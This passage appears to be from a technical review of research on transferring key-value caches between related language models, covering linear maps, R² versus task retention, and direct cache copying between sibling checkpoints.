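An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a token before it has seen any context. The embedding alone accounts for 37% of the variance, so a good part of the final score of 0.83 needs no information about the passage. Word identity may account for more than 37%, since a table with a separate average for each token could capture patterns that a linear function of the embedding misses. But the gap between 37% and the final score is large, and much of it probably reflects context. Kvedaras and Rasymas did not publish this comparison for their Qwen pairs, and Heo and colleagues published nothing like it, so it is unknown whether 37% is typical.

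None of these studies fitted a map between two untrained models either. A wide enough linear map can match distinct word-piece vectors to any targets, even if the vectors are random, as long as there are no more vectors than entries in the layer input (5,120 in Qwen3 14B). The few thousand most common word pieces make up most of ordinary text, so a wide map between two untrained models could score quite well in the lower layers by memorising the targets for those word pieces.

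Two other checks are missing for every pair here: a fit on deliberately mismatched tokens, and a fit between unrelated models with the same tokenizer. Heo and colleagues varied the penalty, the number of source layers, the treatment of RoPE, and the amount and kind of text. Kvedaras and Rasymas verified their software by using the target as its own source, which reproduced the target's outputs exactly. These checks show that the fits are stable and correctly implemented, but not what the maps have learned.

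Related work shows how much such controls can matter. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* passed a large model's internal states to a small one through linear maps trained directly to raise the small model's test scores. It compared this system with four controls: swapping in the large model's states for an unrelated question, removing everything specific to the question, letting the small model send its states to itself, and training the small model on its own. The real system clearly beat all four controls on chemistry questions, but on GSM8K all four did about as well, so the large model's processing of the problem had contributed little there. A ridge map has less opportunity to improve the target without that contribution, because it is fitted only to reproduce the target's cache, but the unrelated-question test would be easy to adapt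 to it.

### Matching representations without matching weights

*Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) found that a linear map can fit two models' activations well even when their weights align only weakly. The paper studied Pythia, a family of research models whose developer trained each size from scratch. A ridge map from the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one reached an R² of 0.84 for internal representations. After the best linear fit between the weights, shuffle tests could not distinguish what remained from noise. These tests covered only the weights, so they don't show how much of the 0.84 comes from word identity.

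Converting the larger model's weights with a dense matrix destroyed the model's function. The study traces this to parts of the network that depend on particular coordinates, including RoPE, the division into heads, and the nonlinear step between layers. For example, suppose the nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If a change of coordinates first turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), the input becomes (0, −1) and the step returns (0, 0). Reversing the change of coordinates then gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

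The large model's weights were still a far better starting point for training the small one than random weights. The study compared copying a subset of those weights unchanged with adjusting the copied weights by least squares. After 30 million tokens of further training, the adjusted version scored 84.0 and the unadjusted one 89.7 (lower is better), but with 33 times as much training both reached 40.0.

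Separately trained models can have a high R² between their activations even when their weights hardly correspond. A similar R² between siblings would have a quite different cause, because their weights started out identical.

### The missing measurement for siblings

Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B come closest to the sibling case. Kvedaras and Rasymas describe them as two generations with the same cache layout, in which 16 layers store keys and values and the other 48 keep a running state. On held-out chat text, the linear map from the older model to the newer reached an R² of 0.772 for keys and 0.716 for values, and the map in the other direction reached 0.783 and 0.726. Compared with Qwen3 8B and 4B, which differ in size, the key scores are slightly lower and the value scores somewhat higher, so R² alone would not be enough to tell which pair has matching shapes.

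Kvedaras and Rasymas do not say whether Qwen3.8-27B was trained from Qwen3.5-27B, so these figures cannot count as sibling results. However, their experiments with the running states suggest that the two models share an ancestor. They measured the KL divergence between the newer model's predictions with a converted cache and its predictions with its own cache, where zero means identical predictions. The divergence was 0.323 when they mapped the keys and values but left the running states empty, and 0.060 when they also copied the older model's states unchanged. When they copied the states of Qwen3.8-27B into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model with a different layout, the divergence was 3.90. Copying should fail in this way between any two models with unrelated coordinates, but it worked between the two 27B models. Both sets of weights are public, so a statistical test like the one Zhu and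 colleagues applied to Llama models might settle the question.

There appears to be no published R² between matching layers of models with a documented common base, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version, or an instruction-tuned model and a coding model. Tao and colleagues fitted ridge maps between sibling DeepSeek checkpoints, but that work is mainly of interest for how the maps compare with copying. Measuring R² would take little compute. Heo and colleagues needed 47 to 87 minutes on one eight-GPU machine to fit each of their wide maps, and a map from one head to its counterpart in a sibling has only 128 inputs.

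The same-family scores cannot fill this gap. An R² of 0.79 from eight layers of a smaller model may well underestimate the score for siblings, because siblings start with the same features in the same coordinates.

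## Direct-reuse experiments: copying a sibling's cache with and without a map

There is no published R² for siblings, but several groups have loaded one sibling's cache into the other and checked what the second model does with it. Most copied the cache unchanged. Tao and colleagues also fitted a ridge map for two of their pairs, so their study compares copying and mapping on true siblings.

### Copying across four model updates

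Tao and colleagues studied four updates in which a developer trained a model further without changing its architecture or size. For each update, the newer model (the target) and the older model (the source) each processed the same texts and answered the same questions from its own cache. The target then loaded the source's cache and answered the questions again. The settings also stayed the same, so any difference between the target's two sets of answers comes from the cache.

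The main task was retrieval. Each text contained records such as "yet:vector", which pair two arbitrary tokens, with about one record for every 16 tokens. Each question gave the first half of a record and asked for the second. General knowledge couldn't predict the pairings, so a correct answer had to come from the cache. Tao and colleagues used six text lengths from 512 to 32,768 tokens, with eight texts per length and 24 questions per text, or 192 questions per length.

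The table shows the results at 32K tokens, where a text holds about 2,000 records. Tao and colleagues give the counts in the last two columns only for V4-Flash, and the other counts follow from their percentages.

| Update | Source, own cache | Target, own cache | Target, copied cache | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 89.58% | 86.46% | 90.62% | 7 of 166 | 15 of 26 |
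| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 98.44% | 97.92% | 97.92% | 1 of 188 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 55.73% | 25.52% | 31.25% | 13 of 49 | 24 of 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 0% | 55.21% | 13.02% | 83 of 106 | 2 of 86 |

Tao and colleagues define the harmful flip rate as the share of answers a model gets right with its own cache but wrong with the copied one. It was 4.22% for GLM, 0.53% for V4.1-Flash, 26.53% for V4-Flash and 78.30% for Qwen. Overall accuracy can hide these losses. V4-Flash-0731 scored higher with the copied cache than with its own, even though it lost more than a quarter of its correct answers.

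The gain for V4-Flash probably arose because the older source model was much better at this task than its successor, and part of that advantage carried over in the cache. A copied cache can therefore score well because the source processed the text better than the target would have, even if the two models' caches are not alike. The GLM gain is only eight answers from eight texts, too few to show that copying helped.

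Qwen's source score of zero is an artefact of the eight-token limit on answers, which the older model used up by writing out its reasoning first. With the older model's cache, the newer model still answered 80.21% of the questions correctly at 512 tokens, compared with 87.50% with its own cache. The loss was large on longer texts, even though Tao and colleagues had realigned the RoPE rotation of the keys.

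They suggest that larger models with stronger retrieval preserve correct answers better. Four pairs are too few to test this, since the updates also differ in architecture and probably in how much the weights changed. A strong retriever may also give the correct token such a wide lead over every other token that its answer survives a disturbance that would change a weaker model's answer. The flip rate therefore depends on the target's confidence as well as on how similar the caches are.

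V4.1-Flash did so well at 32K that Tao and colleagues extended its test to 512K tokens. Copying lowered the target's score by 8.33 percentage points at 256K and by 4.69 at 512K, where it scored 61.46% with the copied cache and 66.15% with its own.

### Copying compared with a fitted map

The ridge map for V4-Flash gave mixed results (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

| Text length | Source, own cache | Target, own cache | Target, copied cache | Target, mapped cache |
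|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 98.96 | 95.31 | 98.96 | 98.44 |
| 2K | 98.96 | 92.19 | 96.35 | 92.19 |
| 4K | 97.92 | 90.10 | 93.23 | 92.71 |
| 8K | 89.58 | 68.75 | 75.00 | 76.04 |
| 16K | 79.17 | 50.52 | 65.10 | 59.38 |
| 32K | 55.73 | 25.52 | 31.25 | 40.10 |

The map was clearly more accurate than copying at 32K, by 8.85 points (95% interval 5.21 to 12.50), but less accurate at 2K and 16K. However, the map was fitted to reproduce the target's own cache, and a perfect map would also reproduce the target's score, including its mistakes. If the methods are judged by how close they came to that score, the ranking reverses at all three lengths. The mapped cache matched the target's score exactly at 2K and came closer to it than copying did at 16K. It was further away at 32K, so its higher accuracy there looks like a reconstruction error that happened to help. Equal scores do not guarantee equal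 answers, and Tao and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the individual predictions.

On V4.1-Flash the map did worse by either standard. The target scored about as well with the mapped cache as with the copied one through 8K tokens, but worse at longer contexts. At 256K it scored 52.60% with the mapped cache and 72.40% with the copied one, and at 512K it scored 40.10% and 61.46%.

Tao and colleagues do not explain this failure, but it may stem from how they calibrated the map. They fitted it on 500 passages of web prose, each 1,024 tokens long, so the longest test text was 512 times the length of a calibration passage. Very long texts may rely on directions that the calibration text hardly used, and ridge regression shrinks those directions. Length alone does not fully explain the failure, since a map fitted in the same way scored above copying on V4-Flash at 32 times the calibration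 length.

The kind of text could also matter. A 512K text contains about 32,000 records, and the target has to distinguish one from all the others. An error in the map too small to affect R² much could make two records hard to tell apart. Copying without a map leaves the differences between records exactly as the source stored them.

The compressed parts of DeepSeek's cache may have been especially hard to map. These models condense groups of tokens into single entries, and a component called the indexer selects which entries to attend to. One kind of compressed state in V4-Flash is labeled C128, which suggests that it condenses 128 tokens into one entry. If so, each calibration passage supplies only eight examples, for a total of 4,000, compared with about 128,000 for the uncompressed states. V4.1-Flash compresses its cache further. Errors in the indexer's own states could also make it miss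 the correct entry, and longer texts have more competing entries.

Tao and colleagues chose how many source layers to use by testing one, two and four on short passages of ordinary prose, where four worked best, so their tuning could not have revealed these problems. Either fitting the map on long texts full of records or penalising its distance from the identity would show which explanation is right.

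### How far the predictions move

Accuracy only shows whether an answer changed from right to wrong or back. To compare the target's full predictions, Tao and colleagues defined Functional Cache Divergence, or FCD. Let p be the target's probabilities for the next token with its own cache, q its probabilities with the copied cache, and m the average of the two. Then

FCD = (50/ln 2) × [KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]

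FCD is 0 if the predictions are identical and 100 if they have no possible token in common. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and copying changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. The model still picks the same token, but FCD is about 9.

For V4-Flash, average FCD on the retrieval task rose from 2.87 at 512 tokens to 30.62 at 32K, but on educational web text it stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 at all six lengths. Tao and colleagues suggest that nearby words and grammar help the model continue a natural text, so its predictions depend less on details far back in the cache. A retrieval question lacks these cues, and longer texts contain more competing records. Low divergence on ordinary prose is therefore poor evidence that a copied or mapped cache has preserved precise facts.

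On prose, a copied cache made the target slightly worse at predicting the real next token at every length. At 32K, the target's first choice matched its usual one 86.62% of the time.

FCD measures how much the target's behavior changes, but not whether the change is for better or worse. At 32K, the average FCD was 63.23 on questions where copying corrected a wrong answer and 66.15 on questions where it made a right answer wrong. A high score indicates that the target is not behaving as it normally would, even if its answers have improved.

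The copied cache also changed longer answers. Tao and colleagues gave V4-Flash-0731 four question-answering tests and scored three of them by F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. The copied cache lowered F1 from 69.3 to 66.3 on HotpotQA and from 61.7 to 54.7 on 2WikiMQA, two tests whose questions require combining several facts. Scores on the other two tests hardly changed. One HotpotQA question asked which of two bands was still together. The target answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache, but with the copied cache it added "is still together", which lowered its F1 from 1.00 to 0.40 although the answer was still right. Another question asked where a man's father had died, and the copied cache changed the answer from the father's city to the son's.

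The serving software caused some of the variation. When Tao and colleagues saved and reloaded the target's own cache on a third test, MultiFieldQA, only 52 of 85 answers were identical. On 2WikiMQA, reloading accounted for about 1.3 points of the 7-point loss.

### A base model with its descendant's cache

Tao and colleagues also copied a cache in the opposite direction, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the base model it came from. The base model, which had not learned to follow instructions, usually repeated the question when given the retrieval prompt and scored 0%. With the post-trained model's cache and no change to its own weights, it scored 91.15% at 2K tokens and 35.42% at 32K.

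The cached text included the instruction to return only the requested word, so the cache contained the post-trained model's processing of that instruction as well as the records. Tao and colleagues checked whether the base model had just needed more than eight tokens to answer. At 4K tokens, they let it continue from its own first eight tokens, and the correct word had a median rank of 30 among its possible next tokens. With the copied cache, the median rank was 2, usually because the model was about to print a space or formatting before the word.

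This is good evidence that the base model can use its descendant's cache without conversion. But the descendant's cache fails completely as a reconstruction of the base model's own cache, because a faithful reconstruction would have led the base model to repeat the question.

### Which layers tolerate copying

Liu and colleagues got worse results from copying. They tested eight pairs in which both models came from the same base, including Llama 3.1 70B with its instruction-tuned version and two adapters for Phi-3.5. On HotpotQA, most targets lost more than half their score when they used the source's whole cache, though the targets still did better than the sources on their own.

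The choice of pairs helps explain the difference from Tao and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues included only tests on which the target was better than the source, so a copied cache always came from the weaker model, whereas in the V4-Flash retrieval test it came from the stronger one.

To find out where the damage arose, Liu and colleagues copied the cache of one layer at a time and had the target compute the rest. They called a layer critical if copying its cache lowered F1 by more than 10%. On average, only 11% of layers were critical. The critical layers differed between model pairs but stayed largely the same across inputs for each pair.

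Testing one layer at a time can miss errors that build up across layers. Tao and colleagues found that replacing only the cache at layer 37 of V4-Flash-0731 changed that layer's attention output by a median of 1.9% of its squared size. When they kept the target's own cache at layer 37 but gave the layer an input altered by copying in earlier layers, the change was 47.3%.

Liu and colleagues' DroidSpeak recomputes the cache in the layers that matter most and copies the rest. Recomputing a layer's keys and values requires that layer's input for every token, which the target lacks if it has skipped the layers below, so DroidSpeak uses the source's input to that layer instead. The target's own layers continue from there, but each restart introduces some error. If layers 16–18, 20 and 25–27 are critical, recomputing only those needs three restarts, while recomputing all of layers 16–27 needs one.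 Liu and colleagues found that recomputing the whole range gave a much smaller error.

DroidSpeak chooses the block of layers to recompute by testing candidates on 50 HotpotQA texts, which takes about three hours for Llama 3 8B on one GPU. For one pair of models, recomputing 11 layers brought F1 to within 5% of the target's normal score. The same blocks also worked on other tests of question answering, summarisation and coding.

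DroidSpeak made prefill 1.7 to 3.1 times faster with little loss of quality, and let a server handle up to four times as many requests. Copying the whole cache saves far more time. For a 40,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced prefill from 4 seconds to 0.08. DroidSpeak's average speedup of 2.1 times roughly halves prefill time, so recomputing the critical layers gives up a substantial part of the possible saving. Applying a linear map would take much less computation, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether one could correct the copied cache at those layers.

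The gains also depend on text length. Tao and colleagues measured a median speedup of 5.08 times on HotpotQA, where the texts had about 14,000 tokens. On BABILong, where they had about 1,700, loading the cache took longer than recomputing it.

### More siblings and an unrelated model

Shi and colleagues tested six sibling pairs in their KVShareArena benchmark. In the simplest comparison, Qwen3-8B answered questions from a cache that another model had computed for exactly the same text. The cache came from either its own base model or DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which shares that base but was trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model.

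On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's F1 was 0.559 with its own cache, 0.484 with the base model's and 0.527 with the sibling's. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the scores were 0.417, 0.353 and 0.410. Qwen3-8B would get part of each score without seeing the documents. Of the improvement that comes from the documents, the base model's cache preserved about 80% on both tests, and the sibling's preserved 91% on HotpotQA and 98% on Qasper.

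Most of the benchmark concerns a harder case, where a system caches several documents separately and joins the caches later. Shi and colleagues adjusted the keys for their new positions, then compared caches from the target with caches from a sibling in 18 tests covering all six pairs. Switching to the sibling's caches lowered F1 by 0.008 on average and by 0.035 at worst. However, joining separate caches already lowers performance a lot, which leaves less room for the switch to lower it further.

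KVPacket, one of the repair methods in the benchmark, was much more sensitive to the source of the cache. It surrounds each cached document with a few trained tokens, which Shi and colleagues trained on the target's own caches. With a sibling's cache, its score fell significantly in 12 of the 18 tests, by up to 0.146. Retraining the tokens on the sibling's caches for about 20 GPU-hours removed the loss. Sibling caches can evidently differ enough to impair a component tuned to one model, even when the model itself still performs well with them.

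Shi and colleagues also gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 a cache from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but comes from a different pretraining run. With position adjustment only, F1 fell by 0.165 on Qasper, 0.183 on MultiFieldQA and 0.214 on HotpotQA. These losses are roughly 80%, roughly 70% and more than 100%, respectively, of the F1 the model gained from the documents when it used its own joined caches. The comparison is approximate because this test used only 100 questions per dataset, but the losses are far larger than 0.035, the largest loss with a sibling's cache.

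Zhou and colleagues tested five related pairs and found that copying a cache could help or hurt. They asked 240 questions about facts that a later record in the text had updated. Qwen3-8B answered 84.2% correctly with its own cache and 76.2% with its base model's, although the first token of its answers did not change. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 72.5% to 82.9% with a cache from Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier generation that may or may not be a sibling. This improvement disappeared when they hid the outdated records, so the older model's cache was not better in general.

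### Evidence for shared coordinates

Copying a cache without a map works only if the source model stores information in coordinates that the target's weights can already use. A fitted map can undo a linear change of coordinates, so a mapped cache can work even when the two models use quite different coordinates. Successful copying is therefore stronger evidence of shared coordinates than successful mapping. The poor results with Qwen3-Coder show that a common architecture is not enough for copying to work.

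Two models can share coordinates and still store different things about a passage, so the large loss between the Qwen3-30B-A3B siblings does not show that their coordinates diverged. Successful copying or mapping also does not mean that two models behave identically. For example, copying worked very well for DeepSeek's base model but completely changed its behaviour.

*merge-accuracy*, a dataset card on Hugging Face, reports a more direct check on the weights. It covers 13 released derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, including versions trained further on Japanese, Thai and Indonesian. For some of these models, the test searched for the reordering of attention heads and hidden units that best aligned the derivative with the base. The original order was the best match in every layer. A faster screen gave the same result for ten other derivatives.

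The card includes a control in which scrambling the order of heads and units in one derivative left the model's computation unchanged, and the test detected the reordering. Adding the difference between Llama's instruction-tuned and base weights to the scrambled model gave a score of 0.110 on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 0.355 when the weights were realigned first. The test can therefore recognise a reordered model, and none of the released models showed that pattern.

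The card deserves limited weight because it names no author, shows no sign of peer review, and gives the number of fully tested language models as three in one place and four in another. Cross-Mergeability, a Hugging Face organisation with one listed member, hosts a dataset of the same name, but the connection between the two is unconfirmed. The method also looks only for reordering, so it would miss a rotation within a head or the more general mixing of value coordinates that attention permits. Still, its result is consistent with the success of copying between siblings, and other researchers could easily repeat the check because the card comes with code and the models are public.

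## Mapped-cache experiments: when good reconstruction preserves behaviour

R² measures how closely a map reproduces the target's keys and values, but the target's behaviour depends on what its attention heads compute from them. A map with a high R² can still badly distort that computation. Most experiments that compare reconstruction with behaviour use same-family models, so their scores don't carry over directly to siblings, but a map can fail in the same ways for any pair of models.

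### A high R² with a useless cache

Suppose a head in the target model has keys with two coordinates, whose variances are 99 and 1. A map recovers the first coordinate exactly but always predicts the second's average. It misses 1% of the total variance, so its R² is 0.99.

Now suppose that the head's queries are nonzero only in the second coordinate. Let two tokens have keys (9, 1) and (−9, −1) and values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the query be (0, 5). With the target's own keys, the dot products are 5 and −5. After division by √2 and the softmax, the first token gets 99.9% of the attention, and the output is almost exactly (1, 0). The mapped keys are (9, 0) and (−9, 0), so both dot products are zero, the tokens get equal attention, and the output is (0.5, 0.5). Any other pair of tokens would also get equal attention.

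A map that recovered only the second coordinate would have an R² of 0.01 but would still reproduce this head's output perfectly. Real queries are rarely so selective, but they weight some directions much more than others.

### Task scores for six same-family pairs

In each of six same-family pairs, Heo and colleagues gave the larger model a cache mapped from the smaller one. They measured retention, which is the larger model's score with the mapped cache divided by its score with its own cache. The benchmarks were HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) and WinoGrande (working out which noun a word refers to).

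| Source and target | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | GSM8K | Average | Average above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 101.0% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 94.0% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 68.8% | 87.5% | 80.7% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 90.6% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 69.4% | 36.6% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 90.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 18.2% | 72.8% | 62.9% |
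| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 43.6% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 3.2% | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 40.7% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 32.7% | 1.6% | 41.6% | 11.1% |

The last column subtracts the score for guessing before dividing. This matters most on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing scores 50%. With one deliberately weakened map, Qwen3 32B scored 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing, but its retention without the subtraction was still 69.2%.

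Four pairs kept 73 to 98% of the target's accuracy on average, while two, both with Ministral 3 14B as the target, kept only 42 to 44%. One of those two, Ministral 3 8B to 14B, is the closest of the six pairs in relative size, so a large size gap can't fully explain the failures.

Retention depends heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 70B kept 97.5% of its accuracy on three easier tests that Heo and colleagues had not used to choose the number of source layers, but only 18.2% on GSM8K. GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps of arithmetic, so one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others.

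If the source model is already running, switching to the target helps only if the target does better with the mapped cache than the source does on its own. In all four better pairs, it did so on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge but not on MMLU or GSM8K, where it did worse than the source. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.1% with its own cache but 14.8% with the mapped one, while the 8B source model scored 56.1%. Even Qwen3 32B, with 95.6% retention, scored 91.0% with the mapped cache, compared with 95.0% for the 14B source model.

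Heo and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower number means better prediction. For Qwen3 14B to 32B, perplexity was 7.63 for the source, 6.79 for the target and 7.33 for the target with the mapped cache. With the mapped cache, the target lost 64% of its advantage over the source, much more than one would expect from the 97.6% average retention. The loss was 63% for Qwen3 8B to 32B and 61% for the Llama pair.

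### Why R² did not predict retention

On the calibration text, the key maps for Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and Ministral 3 3B to 8B both had an R² of 0.84. On HellaSwag, the Llama pair retained 94% of accuracy from 8B to 70B but only 37% from 70B to 8B, which left the 8B model at about 29% accuracy, close to guessing. The Ministral pair retained 93% in both directions.

Across all 12 evaluations (six pairs in both directions), the correlation between key R² on the calibration text and HellaSwag retention was −0.20. Heo and colleagues found a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.57: the cosine similarity between the attention outputs that the target computes from the mapped cache and those it computes from its own cache. In the two-coordinate example, this similarity is only about 0.71 despite the R² of 0.99.

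With only twelve points, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.86 for the attention-output correlation and from −0.69 to 0.42 for R². The intervals overlap, and the evaluations are not independent because they reuse the same models. The example is a better reason to prefer attention outputs than these correlations are. Measuring attention outputs requires a fitted map, so they can't be used to identify suitable pairs in advance.

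Heo and colleagues defined error concentration to measure where the errors fall. For keys, they find the principal directions of a head's queries, weight the squared key error in each direction by the squared size of the queries there, and divide by the unweighted average error. A result above 1 means the errors fall mainly in directions where the queries are large. With weights that sum to 1, the two-coordinate example has a concentration of 2, because all the error lies in the one direction that the queries use. If the queries used only the first coordinate, the concentration would be 0. For values, the weights are the squares of the attention that each token receives, so errors in tokens that get little attention hardly count.

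An error's effect may also depend on its layer. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) translated a block of six layers from GPT-2 to GPT-2, starting at the bottom of the network and then moving the block up. The loss was highest when the block was at either end. They argue that an error near the bottom can grow as it passes through many layers, while an error near the top leaves few layers to correct it. An R² averaged over layers would not show this difference.

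### Unfamiliar text and a nonlinear map

Heo and colleagues next measured R² on HellaSwag text, which they had not used to fit the maps, and replaced the linear maps with small neural networks. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and they trained it on the same calibration text to minimise the same squared error in the keys or values.

| Source and target | Key R², linear | Key R², network | HellaSwag retention, linear | HellaSwag retention, network |
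|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | −0.10 | 0.67 | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | −7.81 | −0.19 | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | −3.22 | −0.14 | 58.7% | 95.5% |

An R² of −7.81 means the squared error was almost nine times the variance of the keys, so predicting the average key every time would have been far better. The maps predicted the values less badly, with an R² of 0.17 and 0.19 for the two failing pairs. The linear maps had learned relationships that held on educational web text but not on HellaSwag. Measuring R² on the test text would have revealed both failures, even though R² on the calibration text did not predict retention.

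The network raised HellaSwag retention by 24 points on one failing pair and 37 on the other. It also reduced error concentration and made the attention outputs much more similar to the target's own. The squared key error fell by a factor of about seven for Ministral 3 3B to 14B and nearly four for 8B to 14B. Heo and colleagues conclude that retention depends on where the errors fall, not on how large they are, but this comparison can't separate the two effects because the network changed both.

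Ministral 3 3B to 8B is stronger evidence that R² can be a poor guide to behaviour. Retention was 93.3% with the linear map, even though its key R² was just below zero. The network raised R² to 0.67 and improved both other measures, but retention fell slightly, so the linear map's errors had apparently done little harm on this test.

The repair was incomplete, as key R² remained negative for both failing pairs. Heo and colleagues report the network's retention only on HellaSwag, not on MMLU or GSM8K, where linear maps had left these pairs at chance and close to zero, respectively. Qu and colleagues later used the same kind of network as a baseline for their own linear maps, on a wider set of tests that includes MMLU and GSM8K.

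### Refitting the values to the attention output

Qu and colleagues got much better results on both Ministral pairs with linear maps in their system CacheBridge, which changes the map's input and what the value map is fitted to. The nonlinear network's success therefore doesn't necessarily mean that linear maps are too simple for these pairs.

Each map in CacheBridge reads one source head per selected layer instead of all eight. Reading more than two heads lowered the error in the keys and values without raising accuracy, as described in the theory section. One head was slightly too few. Before any other change, reading one head gave 75.00% on HellaSwag for Qwen3 14B to 32B, about three points less than reading all eight.

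To make up for the narrow input, Qu and colleagues adjust the value maps to reproduce the target's attention output. They use 24 long documents with four questions each:

1. The source processes a document, and the initial maps convert its cache.
2. The target processes a question. At each layer, the procedure computes the attention output twice for the same query, once from the mapped cache and once from the target's own.
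3. A ridge regression finds the change to the value map that best removes the difference between the two outputs. The key map stays fixed.
4. The procedure adds the change to the value map and moves up to the next layer, so that each correction allows for those below it.

Suppose a document has two tokens, with values 10 and 0. The target's own keys give them attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 9. The mapped keys give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is 6 even if the mapped values are exactly right. Multiplying the value map by 1.5 restores the output to 9 but makes the reconstruction worse, because the first stored value is now 15 instead of 10.

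Qu and colleagues limit the correction so that, on the original calibration text, the squared size of the change can't exceed 1% of the value map's squared error. The initial map was already very close to the least-squares optimum, so the correction can add only about 1% to that error, which would lower a value R² of 0.65 to about 0.646.

This tiny loss of accuracy went with a large gain in task scores. Across five same-family pairs and ten tests, average retention rose from 72.26% to 99.94%:

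| Source and target | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B to 14B | 55.89% | 94.09% |
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 93.89% | 104.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 37.31% | 96.23% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 83.29% | 99.61% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 90.94% | 104.90% |

The correction improved results for 45 of the 50 combinations of model pair and test. On the six chat and reasoning tests, which include HellaSwag and GSM8K, every pair retained at least 84%. Heo and colleagues' linear maps retained 18% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and 3% for Ministral 3 3B to 14B. The prompts and software differed, but linearity alone is unlikely to explain such low retention.

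The Ministral pairs did fairly well even before the correction. Qu and colleagues used the same number of source layers as Heo and colleagues for these pairs, so reading one head per layer cut the input for 3B to 14B from 20,480 numbers to 2,560. The wide maps may have fitted patterns specific to the calibration text, which would explain their very negative R² on HellaSwag. But Ministral 3 3B to 8B worked reasonably well with 26,624 inputs, so width can't be the only cause.

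The correction changed the training text as well as the objective. The initial maps were fitted only on educational web text, while the correction used long documents with questions, which resemble several of the tests. All five combinations that did not improve involved chat or reasoning tests. A fairer comparison would refit the value maps to the values themselves on the same 24 documents.

Retention also varied oddly with the number of source layers. For Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, retention on Qasper was 69% with 16 layers, 110% with the 20 that Qu and colleagues chose, and 8% with 24. This may be because only the 20-layer setting included the correction. If not, a change of four layers had an implausibly large effect, and the choice of 20 needs independent confirmation.

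Multi-turn conversations were harder than single questions. When Qwen3 14B took over a conversation from the 8B model, it retained only 31% with the standard map. A larger map with a wider input raised this to 89%, so the extra size is sometimes worthwhile.

### Training the maps on the target's predictions

After the least-squares fit, KV-Lingo also trains its maps on the target's final predictions. The target processes the same continuation of a conversation twice, once with its own cache of the prompt and once with the mapped cache. Gradient training then adjusts the maps to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. Both language models are frozen during this training, and the maps remain linear.

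The table shows the divergence in the replication by Kvedaras and Rasymas on Qwen3 8B and 4B, a same-family pair, and in the original study:

| Direction | Replication, before training | Replication, after | Original, before training | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 0.322 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| 4B to 8B | 0.162 | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.021 |

Training reduced the divergence by a factor of four to six. The replication used 2,000 training steps instead of 5,000 and less text for the initial fit, which may be why its final figures are about twice the original ones. Before training, the 8B to 4B maps in the two studies had almost the same key R² (0.802 and 0.815) but very different divergences (0.322 and 0.117). Part of that gap may come from differences in the test conversations rather than from R² being a poor predictor of divergence.

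Kvedaras and Rasymas found a similar improvement between Kimi-Linear-48B and Kimi-VL-A3B, which have different architectures. With maps from the least-squares fit, Kimi-VL repeated an access code from earlier in the text in 42 of 100 trials. After training, it succeeded every time, and the maps were still linear.

Training made less difference for Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, which may be siblings. With the running states copied and the keys and values mapped by least squares, Qwen3.8 matched its own scores on question answering and recall before any training. Training reduced the divergence from 0.059 to 0.019 but left those scores about the same. The fitted maps for this pair had a slightly lower key R² than those for Qwen3 8B and 4B, yet the divergence before training was several times smaller. One reason may be that the map covers only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Another may be that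 closely related models need less correction.

CacheBridge and KV-Lingo both improved behaviour greatly while still using linear maps, so in many of the failures the main limit was probably the map's training objective and training text, not its linear form. Some relationships between caches may still be nonlinear. *BridgeKV*, which translates caches between Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, reports that simple linear layers worked reasonably well in early experiments but warns that one linear projection cannot correct nonlinear differences between models. Heo and colleagues' neural network also helped without any change of objective. But when Qu and colleagues compared CacheBridge with that kind of network and two other methods, CacheBridge matched or beat the best of the three in 38 of 50 combinations of model pair and test. The comparison did not include KV-Lingo.

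### Scores above 100%

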